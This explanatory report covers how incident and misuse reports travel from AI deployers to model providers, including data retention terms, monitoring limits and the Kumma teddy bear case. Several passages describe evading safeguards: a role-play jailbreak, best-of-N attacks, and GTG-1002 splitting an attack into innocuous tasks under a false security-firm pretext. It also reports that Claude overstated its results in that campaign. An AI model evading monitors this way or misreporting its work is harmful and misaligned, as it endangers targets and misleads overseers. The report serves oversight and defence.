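# Passing incident and misuse reports from AI deployers back to model providers

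## The companies between a model and its users

An upstream report is a message from a company that uses another company's AI model, or sells a product based on one, telling the model's maker that something has gone wrong. The maker, called the model provider, is a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that develops a model and offers it to others, often through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send text to the model and receive text back. An integrator is a company that builds a product on that model. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or an employer, that uses the finished product under its own authority. One firm can be both an integrator and a deployer, and "downstream company" refers to either when the difference does not matter.

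The term "upstream" comes from the study of supply chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Their automated search started from 36 model providers and drew on more than 13,000 public documents. They found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after they dropped rarely mentioned names. Firms often hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. Coverage is densest around the large providers where the search began, and public documents leave out private deals, so the map probably misses many ordinary deployers at the far end of the chain.

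### One request, from a customer to the model

Suppose a bank's customer uses the chat window on the bank's website to ask how long she has to dispute a card payment. The bank (the deployer) bought the assistant from a software company (the integrator). The integrator built it on another company's model, which it reaches through a cloud platform, a business that rents out computing power and hosts models from several providers. Four companies contribute to the answer, but the customer sees only the bank's logo.

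Each of these companies may control the system prompt, tools, logs or weights. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the customer's question and that take precedence over it. Tools are functions that the software lets the model call, such as one that looks up a balance. Logs are stored records of the model's inputs and outputs. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model.

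| Company | System prompt | Tools | Logs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (deployer) | Adds instructions of its own, if the product allows it | Grants or refuses access to its own systems | Keeps chat records and complaints | No control |
| Software company (integrator) | Writes the product's instructions | Chooses and connects them | Keeps the product's logs and picks the retention setting on its cloud account | No control, unless it runs an open model itself |
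| Cloud platform | Carries it to the model | May supply some ready-made | Stores prompts and outputs where the setting or the model calls for it | Holds and runs a copy |
| Model provider | Writes a foundation layer | Trains the model to use them | Sees them only where the arrangement shares data | Develops and updates them |

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how model providers write the foundation layer of the system prompt and companies further down append their own text, mostly without seeing what the others wrote. The layers change what the model does. The researchers tested six commercial models with the same demographic information in either the user's message or the system prompt, and all six produced more biased descriptions of people when it was in the system prompt. A provider that tests its model under its own instructions may therefore never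 see the behaviour that the bank's customer encountered.

A company that neither made the model nor sells the product can hold the logs and weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, hosts models from several providers on a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, AWS copies each provider's software into accounts that AWS operates, and the providers cannot access those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. AWS's *Data retention* describes an exception for certain models, which are available only to customers who accept a setting that allows AWS to keep prompts and outputs and share them with the model provider. Under the opposite setting, zero data retention, AWS neither stores nor shares the data. The cloud customer, here the software company, chooses the setting, and the bank may not know which one it chose.

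Other routes are shorter. An integrator can call the provider's own API, in which case the question does pass through the provider's machines. An integrator can also download a model with public weights and run it on its own computers. The provider may then never learn that the product exists.

Suppose the assistant tells the customer that she has 120 days, when the bank's rule is 60. The bank may have given it an old leaflet. The software company's instructions may have sent it to the wrong document, or a tool may have returned the deadline for a different kind of card. Or the model may have been given the correct text and still produced the wrong answer. To find the cause, someone has to combine information that different companies hold. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which traces a similar chain from the developer to the person who feels the effects, concludes that no single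 actor in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works.

Who can repair the fault depends on where it lies. The bank can replace a leaflet by itself, but if the model is at fault, other products on the same model may share the defect, and only the provider can remove it at the source. *AI Supply Chains* (2025), which uses the example of a healthcare app built on another organisation's language model, warns that where organisations communicate poorly, a flaw in a model update can spread to countless downstream components.

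Testing before release will not find all such faults. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) judge that a model's original developer is unlikely to be able to predict the risks of every modification other companies make, whether by further training or by building software around the model. They are writing about modifications that raise risk, such as those that weaken a safeguard, but the point also applies to the bank's less serious problem, because the provider did not know about the leaflet, the tool or the card.

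### What there is to report

The wrong deadline is a failure because the system did something its makers did not intend, and nobody was trying to cause it. A jailbreak is a deliberate input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a visitor to the bank's chat window might get instructions for cloning a payment card by asking the assistant to play a criminal in a film script. Misuse is the use of a model for a harmful or forbidden purpose, and it often needs no jailbreak. A fraudster can make an ordinary-looking request for the assistant to polish a text message that appears to come from the bank. But a researcher who jailbreaks the assistant to test it, and reports the result, has not misused it.

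Those words describe what the system did or what someone did with it, while "incident" and "near miss" describe the outcome. If the customer trusts the 120 days, misses the real deadline and loses her money, the failure is an incident, an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm. If a bank employee spots the error in the transcript and calls her in time, it is a near miss. The two are about equally useful for repairing the model, since the fault is the same. They differ a good deal in how likely anyone is to record them, and also in how the law treats them. The EU AI Act's reporting duties, for instance, apply to a narrower category of "serious incident".

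Authors differ in how they use terms such as "flaw", "incident" and "hazard". In *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a "flaw", their broadest term, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. They define an "incident" as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, so a successful jailbreak can count as one even if it hurts nobody. They use "hazard", a term from safety engineering, for conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that security specialists call much the same thing a "vulnerability". A bank's complaints department and a model provider's security team could easily classify the same event differently.

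### How word reaches the provider

A model provider can learn of an event through its own abuse monitoring, which means screening prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. Cloud platforms do this too, but a provider can screen only the traffic that reaches it. The method suits events that can be recognized from the text, such as a series of requests for card-cloning instructions. It can miss a wrong dispute deadline, because the error looks like ordinary text.

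An upstream report can supply information that the text lacks. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, places the companies that face users at the boundary between AI systems and the public. These companies hear the complaint, know the rule that the assistant got wrong and can look up their own instructions and tools. But in the bank's case, the customer complains to the bank, the bank has to recognise a fault in the software and tell the software company, and the software company has to suspect the model and tell the provider, perhaps through the cloud platform. If any of them treats the matter as closed once the customer has received an apology, the report doesn't reach the provider.

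Reports can also come from outside the chain. A journalist might ask ten banks' assistants the same question and publish the answers, or a researcher might find a jailbreak and write to the provider. Outsiders bring independence and expertise that the companies may not have, but they see only the product's interface, and the same model can be offered through many interfaces. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, an API and other companies' products, such as the programming tool Cursor. Someone who gets a strange answer in a chat window often cannot tell which model produced it, let alone which version. Outsiders also don't always write to the provider, and Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks appear on social media instead.

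### Reports to an authority, and two meanings of "provider"

A downstream company may report to a public authority as well as to the model's provider, and the two reports serve different purposes. The provider can retrain the model, add a filter or close a fraudster's account. An authority cannot do these things itself, but it can investigate, demand documents and, where the law allows, order a change or impose a fine. It can therefore also act against a provider that knew of a fault and did not fix it. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports about AI flaws do not share them with other groups by default, so a report to one cannot replace a report to the other.

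In the EU AI Act, "provider" often means the company behind the finished system. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, while the company that embeds that model in an application and determines the application's purpose is the provider of an AI system. One of his examples is a software firm that builds a model into a tool for screening job applicants. Such a firm would ordinarily be called an integrator, but the Act calls it a provider. In the bank's case, the software company is the provider of the system. A rule requiring the bank to "inform the provider" would therefore send its report to the software company, and the model provider would learn of the matter only if the software company passed it on.

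A company that trains an existing model further on its own data may become the provider of a new model, and Teichmann says guidance is urgently needed on where that threshold lies. The research literature also departs from the Act's terms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, for instance, uses "deployer" to mean the organisation that adapts a model for a particular use, which in the example is again the software company and not the bank.

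### The problem as researchers put it in 2023

The lack of a way to report problems back to a model's maker is an old complaint by the field's standards. In *Ecosystem Graphs*, Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2023) documented which AI products depended on which models and which models depended on which data. By 16 March 2023, they had recorded 262 assets (64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications) from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. They tried to fill in a card for each asset, including how people should report downstream problems with it. For many assets, they looked but found no reporting method.

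The links in the graph by Bommasani and colleagues show how companies build one thing from another, and tracing them backwards shows the path that feedback would take. They compared AI with cars. When drivers in the United States report faults in several models of car, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can trace the faults to a part that the cars share, and when a batch of brakes turns out to be defective, established procedures lead to a recall of the cars that contain them. AI had no such body or infrastructure. Many assets, they wrote, lacked any mechanism for monitoring their use, "let alone publicly-disclosed means for relaying feedback and incident reports upstream".

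That claim was narrower than it may seem, since it covered only public channels and referred to many assets without giving a count. The researchers expected business partners to talk in private. They thought that if users of the education company Khan Academy had trouble with its GPT-4 tutor, Khan Academy and OpenAI would probably work out together where the problem lay. They worried mainly about consumers, who had no such partner to call.

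That observation is now out of date, at least for the largest providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run public reporting channels, which are among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. Disclosure is less consistent across the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on what they publish about monitoring after release, including whether they explain how outsiders can report flaws and how they handle reports of misuse. The average was 43%, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. A company with a low score publishes little, but it may still have private arrangements with its customers. However, IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses and scored highest on this measure, disclosed that they lack information from deployers even about how much people use their models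 and for what.

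## What a model provider can and cannot see of its model in use

A provider whose customers tell it little can still check its own records, if it has any. That depends mainly on whether the customer's text reaches the model through the provider's own app, its API with ordinary logging, its API under zero data retention, a cloud platform, or a downloaded copy of the weights. Companies rewrote the terms for several of these routes during 2026, some more than once. The terms described below are those in place in November 2026.

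### The provider's own app and its API

A provider sees most in its own app, where it runs the model, the interface and the accounts. Anthropic already kept inputs and outputs from its Free, Pro and Max plans before it tightened its rules for businesses, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible businesses, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that it does not extend to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans.

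Providers keep records of ordinary API use for some weeks. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API for abuse monitoring and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI needs them to protect its services or a third party. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as fraud or weapons. Google keeps prompts, added context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days, according to the February 2026 version of its *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic sets a minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, which its *Covered Models* lists as needing extra safeguards. For Anthropic's other models, a reply on the Microsoft Q&A forum, which is not a contractual commitment, gives a usual period of roughly 7 to 30 days, and up to two years for sessions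 flagged for policy violations.

Software screens stored conversations first, and people normally see only what it flags. A conversation that is not flagged usually expires without anyone reading it. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the conversations the company retains from business users of its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Google likewise allows authorised employees to assess flagged content.

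The terms also restrict what the provider may do with the records. Google uses data logged for abuse monitoring solely to enforce its policies. OpenAI does not use API data to train or improve its models unless the customer opts in. The bank assistant's wrong dispute deadline broke no usage policy, so the error could stay in a log for a month without anyone at the provider having a reason, or in Google's case permission, to look for it. A provider that keeps full logs may therefore know hardly more about ordinary failures than it would without them.

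### The API under zero data retention

OpenAI grants zero data retention only to customers it has approved. Approved customers can instead choose a weaker control, called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their prompts and responses out of the abuse logs but lets some features keep storing data for the customer's own use. Even under zero data retention, batch processing, fine-tuning and uploaded files leave stored data, and OpenAI keeps any image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. Customers who use either control become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report.

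Under zero data retention, the provider's automated checks still read each exchange as it passes and can block it, but they keep no record of it. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains, the existing checks evaluate each interaction individually, so a request that looks harmless by itself will pass even if the same customer sent nine related ones that morning.

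OpenAI can also withdraw the arrangement for particular customers and models, with written notice, in two ways. It can keep the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. Or, when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

Anthropic went further in June 2026 and ended zero data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Until a new monitoring scheme is ready, however, it now lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. A bank that uses Fable for its staff may therefore qualify when a software company that sells a Fable-based product does not, although Anthropic lets the sellers of certain products offer the option to their own eligible business customers.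 Anthropic's classifiers still screen all this traffic in real time.

### Cloud platforms and downloaded weights

On a cloud platform, the company that screens the traffic is often not the company that made the model. The table draws on Google Cloud's terms and AWS's retention rules. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, it uses the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The row for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure relies on a Microsoft employee's forum answer, Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

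| Model and platform | What the platform keeps | How long | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Prompts, once a classifier has detected suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google; customers with a master agreement are exempt by default |
| Claude Fable and OpenAI's recent GPT models on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google's staff for flagged prompts; automated tools of Google and the model provider for the rest |
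| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | AWS only |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock, except open-weight ones | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days (February 2025) | Microsoft, not OpenAI |

The Bedrock rules have changed since Fable's release. In June 2026, Fable 5 customers had to accept a setting that let AWS share prompts and outputs with the model provider. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that this broke with the platform's practice for every earlier model. AWS now classes that setting as legacy and shares no content with any provider. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to Fable, but AWS employees carry it out. Providers may have received some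 information in summary form, because a June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to compile classifier metrics and share them with providers, without the underlying text. A provider might have learned from these metrics that fraud flags had doubled, for example.

The public terms for Fable on Google's platform are not quite consistent. Google Cloud requires customers to enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says that the retained data stays in Google's environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools examine the logs where Google stores them. Even then, it would be unclear whether an Anthropic employee can read a flagged conversation.

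OpenAI cannot see what Microsoft's Azure platform stores about the use of OpenAI's models. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, however, Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's safety team even when the customer picks the option hosted on Azure. If an integrator built the same product on Claude and an OpenAI model in the same account, Anthropic may see a flagged conversation, but OpenAI would not.

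When a company downloads a model's weights and runs the model itself, the provider receives no usage data. Any logs stay with that company, and nobody else screens the traffic. Open-weight models can also face lighter retention rules on cloud platforms. AWS, for example, exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the retention that applies to OpenAI's other models. The provider of an open model has to rely on its own tests, what people publish and what users choose to tell it.

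### What a full transcript leaves out

Even with every word of a conversation and permission to read it, a provider often cannot tell whether an answer was true, because that can depend on facts outside the text, such as a bank's current rules. It does not know what the user did next, and it may not know who was harmed, especially if that person never used the system. It sees the model's output, which may differ from what the user read, because the integrator's software can shorten an answer, convert its units, merge it with a database record or act on it without showing it to anyone.

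How much these gaps matter depends on the failure. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant for a child's antibiotic dose and receives twice the correct amount. If the prompt contains the child's correct weight, a pharmacist who read the transcript could spot the mistake. But if the software fetched another child's weight, the model's arithmetic is right and the transcript looks faultless. The hospital holds the decisive evidence: the chart, the prescription, the record of what the nurse gave, and the child's condition afterwards.

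A shortlist can be biased without the bias showing in any one transcript. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening tool built on the model puts forward 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The rates are 30% and 18%, yet each of the 400 assessments may read as a sensible comment on one CV. Seeing the gap requires comparing results across applicants, and judging whether bias explains it also requires their qualifications. The employer has the results and the qualifications, or can get them. The integrator may have the scores and knows the cut-off that its software applied. The provider has at most 400 separate requests, with no record of who got an interview. It can run its own tests with matched CVs, but not with the integrator's instructions to the model.

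The transcript is most of the evidence of a jailbreak, since it contains both the input and the forbidden output. The provider holds the transcript on its own API with logging, the platform holds it on Bedrock, and only the customer holds it under zero data retention or with downloaded weights. Failed attempts are informative too. Anthropic describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A check that examines each variation separately could miss the overall attack, and could also miss a final variation that succeeds.

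When fraud is spread over several accounts, each account shows only part of it. One account asks for a polite text message about a missed delivery, another for a payment form and a third for a translation of both. None of these requests is suspicious on its own. Whoever runs the accounts can see what links them, which may be a shared payment card, a shared network address or similar wording. The provider can see this link if the fraudsters signed up with it directly. If they use an integrator's product, the provider may see only a single API customer, while the integrator has the users' names. The victims and their banks have the proof that anyone lost money. If a fraudster spreads the work over three providers, none of them can see the full pattern.

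So the provider is best placed to detect the jailbreak, may be able to detect the fraud, and depends on others to tell it about the dose and the shortlist.

### How a rare fault disappears

Even where customers hold the evidence of a fault, each may have too little of it to notice anything. In a plausible hypothetical case, 200 companies each run 20,000 conversations a month on the same model, and a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Each company would have one case every five months on average. Together they would have 40 cases a month in 4 million conversations.

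Suppose that companies notice 30% of the cases and pass on 10% of those they notice. Then:

reports per month = companies × conversations per company × fault rate × share noticed × share passed on

= 200 × 20,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 1.2

The provider receives a report of one case in 33. A typical company notices one case about every 17 months and, at these rates, would send the provider a report about once in 14 years. If cases occur at random, the chance that a given company has two or more in any given month is under 2%, so an employee who notices one could reasonably take it for a one-off.

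Because the formula is a product, doubling any factor doubles the number of reports, but some factors have more room to rise than others. The share that companies notice can grow by a factor of 3.3 before it reaches 100%, while the share that they pass on can grow tenfold. A second report gives the provider its first hint that the problem recurs, so the table also includes the chance of receiving at least two in a month, assuming that reports arrive independently.

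| Change, with everything else as before | Expected reports a month | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 34% |
| Twice as many companies, or twice as many conversations each | 2.4 | 69% |
| Companies notice every case | 4 | 91% |
| Companies pass on half of what they notice | 6 | 98% |
| Companies pass on all that they notice | 12 | over 99% |
| Companies notice every case and pass on all of them | 40 | over 99% |

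A higher fault rate also brings in more reports, but it harms more customers. If the fault occurred once in 10,000 conversations, the provider would receive 12 reports a month and customers would suffer 400 cases.

Real faults are spread less evenly. Suppose all 40 cases occur at five companies, because only those five use the tool that triggers the fault. Each company then has eight cases a month and notices two or three, enough to see a pattern without the provider's help. Pooling reports helps most when a fault is spread thinly across companies. The factors can also affect each other. People notice a dangerous answer more readily than a slightly wrong one, and they may be more willing to report it, so dramatic cases will be overrepresented in the reports that arrive. But companies also withhold reports because of cost, legal concerns and reputation, and these pressures may be strongest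 for the most serious failures.

Even with logs, a provider that searched all 4 million conversations without a report would mostly flag harmless ones, because real cases are so rare. Suppose its detector caught all 40 cases and wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would raise about 4,000 false alarms, so roughly 1% of its flags would be genuine. A single good report describes the fault and the conditions under which it appears, so the provider can search for that specific fault, if its terms permit. With 30 days of logs, it might find most of the other cases from the past month. If half the traffic ran under zero data retention, the same search would reach about 20 of the 40.

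### Patterns that only the provider can see

The calculation assumes that the customers are honest and that the trouble happens to them. In much misuse, the customer is responsible, and nobody downstream wants to report it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions another variant, in which criminals steal a legitimate company's credentials and use the model at its expense. The company may not notice, but a provider that compares this week's traffic with last week's is more likely to.

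In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and got into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it while banning accounts, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

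No upstream report could have replaced that detection, because no good-faith integrator or deployer was involved and the targets could not tell which model, if any, was behind the intrusion. The logs alone would also have overstated the attackers' success, since by Anthropic's account Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. Only the targets could say what the attackers had taken. The account comes from Anthropic itself, which has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works.

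Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as its reason for retention, because classifiers can detect them only by looking across many requests. OpenAI agrees about the problem. In a press briefing covered by Axios, its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Either conversation could come from a defender, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

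A provider can sometimes find patterns across many conversations without having a person read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system in which a language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, software groups similar conversations, and the model writes a summary of each group, leaving out private details, for analysts to browse. The researchers ran it on a million conversations from Anthropic's chat app. Among other things, they found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was hard to see in any single conversation.

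This method protects privacy partly by dropping groups that contain too few users, which makes it less useful for finding rare faults. Forty wrong deadlines among 4 million conversations would probably fall below the threshold or be absorbed into a large group about payment disputes. The summary also wouldn't show that the deadlines were wrong. The method is better suited to studying what many people do with a model and to detecting coordinated misuse on a large enough scale to show up in the groups. Providers seldom share what they learn this way. Wan and colleagues list the use of models after release, and its effects, among the subjects on which developers disclose least.

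### What zero data retention protects and what it costs

Many companies could not use these models if the provider kept their text. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers with highly confidential data do not want its staff to review their prompts, or have no right to allow it. Banks, hospitals and law firms told Anthropic much the same. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information, and when another company starts storing such data, the customer has to notify every client and change contracts. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relays press reports from June 2026. In a single anonymous comment on a discussion site, quoted by InfoQ, a consultant said that a large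 Dutch bank forbids Anthropic's models on Microsoft's platform because of how the data flows.

A store of confidential prompts from thousands of companies would also attract thieves, investigators and litigants, and the surest protection is not to retain the text. But without it, the provider cannot connect requests over time, which weakens its defence against patient attackers. It also cannot go back to a conversation after someone reports a problem, so the customer has to supply the text.

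The first loss is real, but its size is uncertain because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives detection rates with and without retention in its announcements. It should be greatest for the most capable models, where a single successful attack can do the most damage, and those are the models for which Anthropic requires retention. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the requirement essential but predicted that customers would dislike it and that it could hurt the business if competitors did not follow. The second loss is avoidable if customers keep their own logs and are willing to send an extract. In the cases of the wrong dose and the biased shortlist, the provider loses little under zero data retention, because its logs would not have contained the decisive evidence.

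Both companies have since moved towards a compromise in which software looks for patterns across requests but the customer keeps the text. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026, and it was part of the API terms by November. The customer stores its content on its own infrastructure, and automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in stages from the autumn of 2026, is similar. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.

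These schemes restore much of the lost memory, at least for misuse. They look for attacks, though, so a mistaken dispute deadline is no more likely to trigger an alert than before. They also change who reads the evidence. Under Anthropic's scheme, flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what happened, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Under OpenAI's, the customer may choose to share the relevant content to appeal a decision, explain legitimate work or help an investigation. The provider might learn that something classed as cyber misuse occurred at a certain bank on a certain day, but the bank would have to tell it which prompt got past the provider's safeguards.

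## Whether companies report failures to the provider, and why many do not

The calculation of how a rare fault disappears assumed that companies pass on 10% of the failures they notice. Some direct evidence of what they do comes from developers who build software on models others have trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked these developers which failures worry them, what they do about them and what gets in the way.

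### What developers do when a model fails

The researchers interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and used 16 of the interviews. They recruited most of the developers through Hugging Face, a public library of downloadable models, where they contacted 667 users and 13 took part. They then surveyed 86 IT workers who had built AI software. Finally, they sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, into the kinds of failure the interviewees had described.

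In interviews, Gao and colleagues asked developers what they would do next if they found a particular failure in a product already in use, which gave them an obvious chance to mention reporting it to the model's provider. The researchers drew 15 practices from the answers to this and other questions, ranging from filtering a model's output to consulting the company's legal team, but reporting to the provider was not among them. The survey doesn't measure how common such reporting is, because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

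Eleven of the 16 developers dealt with failures locally, adjusting the model or the software around it until the results were acceptable. One changed the prompt when the model talked about things it should have avoided. Another developer's team, which was working on speech recognition for children in rural areas, collected recordings of more accents and trained the model further. Others switched to a different model. Repairs like these can work well for one product while leaving the original model unchanged for everyone else.

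Half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models and data to prevent failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models and then don't have to think much about the ethical side. A developer who assumes the supplier has handled a problem has less reason to suspect the model when something goes wrong.

Companies probably never get as far as deciding whether to report many failures. Of the practices in the survey, collecting users' feedback about failures had the lowest average, 2.86 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task), and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Only seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned monitoring inputs and outputs after release. Companies that notice a failure may struggle to trace it. In the survey, 87% agreed that it is hard to see why a model behaves as it does, and interviewees described trouble reproducing failures they had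 observed.

Developers pay less attention to misuse than to bad output, and those who seldom look for misuse will have little of it to report. Survey respondents tested for misuse less often than for faults in the model's behaviour (2.94 against 3.22 on the same scale), and only five interviewees raised malicious use as a concern. In the incident database, malicious use accounted for 27.7% of entries and irresponsible or unintended use for 30.9%, though an entry could fall into more than one category.

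Most of the study's participants work on general software, and only two of the 16 interviewees worked on systems whose failure could cause death, major property damage or environmental harm. Many participants download a model and adapt it, so they may have no account with its maker and no obvious contact there. A hospital or bank that pays for a commercial API could behave differently. The study also did not count failures or reports, so it does not show what share of failures companies report to providers, and the 10% remains an assumption.

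### What incident databases add

Public databases record failures that became known, by whatever route. Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports and says that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites the 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, for a count of 362 in all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. TechRound, a news site, gives 346 for 2025, based on a review by the publication Cybernews. The database keeps revising its counts, including those for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), so small differences like this are to be expected.

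The database's editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). A later roundup by Atherton (2026) reports 148 more between May and July, which brought the numbering to 1618. The gap in the numbering between the two batches implies about 109 additions from February to April, so the editors added roughly 40 incidents a month over the nine months. Not all of these incidents were recent. The summer batch includes a cluster of cases from Kosovo and some that the editors found by working through older reporting.

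Forty cases a month is very few for the whole world. In the hypothetical example of 200 companies using one model, a single rare fault produced that many.

The entries also reflect what journalists cover. A wrong dispute deadline that the bank corrected with an apology would probably not make the news. In TechRound's count, 179 of the 346 cases for 2025 involved deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, tags 51% of incidents as intentional.

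According to the tracker, only 2% of the incidents arose before deployment. Nearly all of them therefore happened while a system was in use, when a downstream company might have been able to notice them. But the database cannot show whether any such company told the provider, because private messages do not appear in press coverage. When Gao and colleagues tried to sort the entries by type of application, they found that some did not make clear which model was involved. The rising count is evidence that there is more to report, but it is not a good measure of how much companies tell providers.

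### The teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

In one well-documented case, the provider learned of a fault from outsiders. In 2025, the Singapore company FoloToy was selling Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used a chatbot to talk to children through a built-in speaker. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and owners could choose other models on a website. FoloToy integrated the model into the bear and sold the bear directly to families.

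*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Kumma and two other AI toys by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. In short exchanges about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject, though it also told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Its safeguards failed in longer conversations, of ten minutes to an hour. When a researcher mentioned sexual "kink", the bear described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations it introduced sexual themes that nobody had raised.

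OpenAI already knew that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, and had said so publicly in August 2025. The testers showed what that weakness did in a particular toy, under FoloToy's settings.

The sexual conversations took place on GPT-4o, but the bear was running on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Press accounts tended to merge the two. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentioned advice on igniting matches when it explained why OpenAI had acted, though OpenAI could not have fixed another company's model. Complete reporting would have required sending reports to both providers and recording which model was running at the time.

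Before publishing its findings, PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on companies that use its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require those companies to keep minors safe, and said that it monitors its services for violations and offers tools to detect harmful content. PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. In a statement dated the next day, PIRG said OpenAI had told the group it had suspended the developer for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). The developer, FoloToy, may have written to OpenAI privately, but as far as the record shows, the information reached OpenAI from the testers through their published report.

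FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then halted sales of all its products and began a company-wide safety audit (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*). The audit took about a week. When sales resumed later in November, FoloToy said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety rules. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG found in December that Kumma no longer explained matches or kinks. Combs (2025) also reports that PIRG said FoloToy had changed the toy after the audit.

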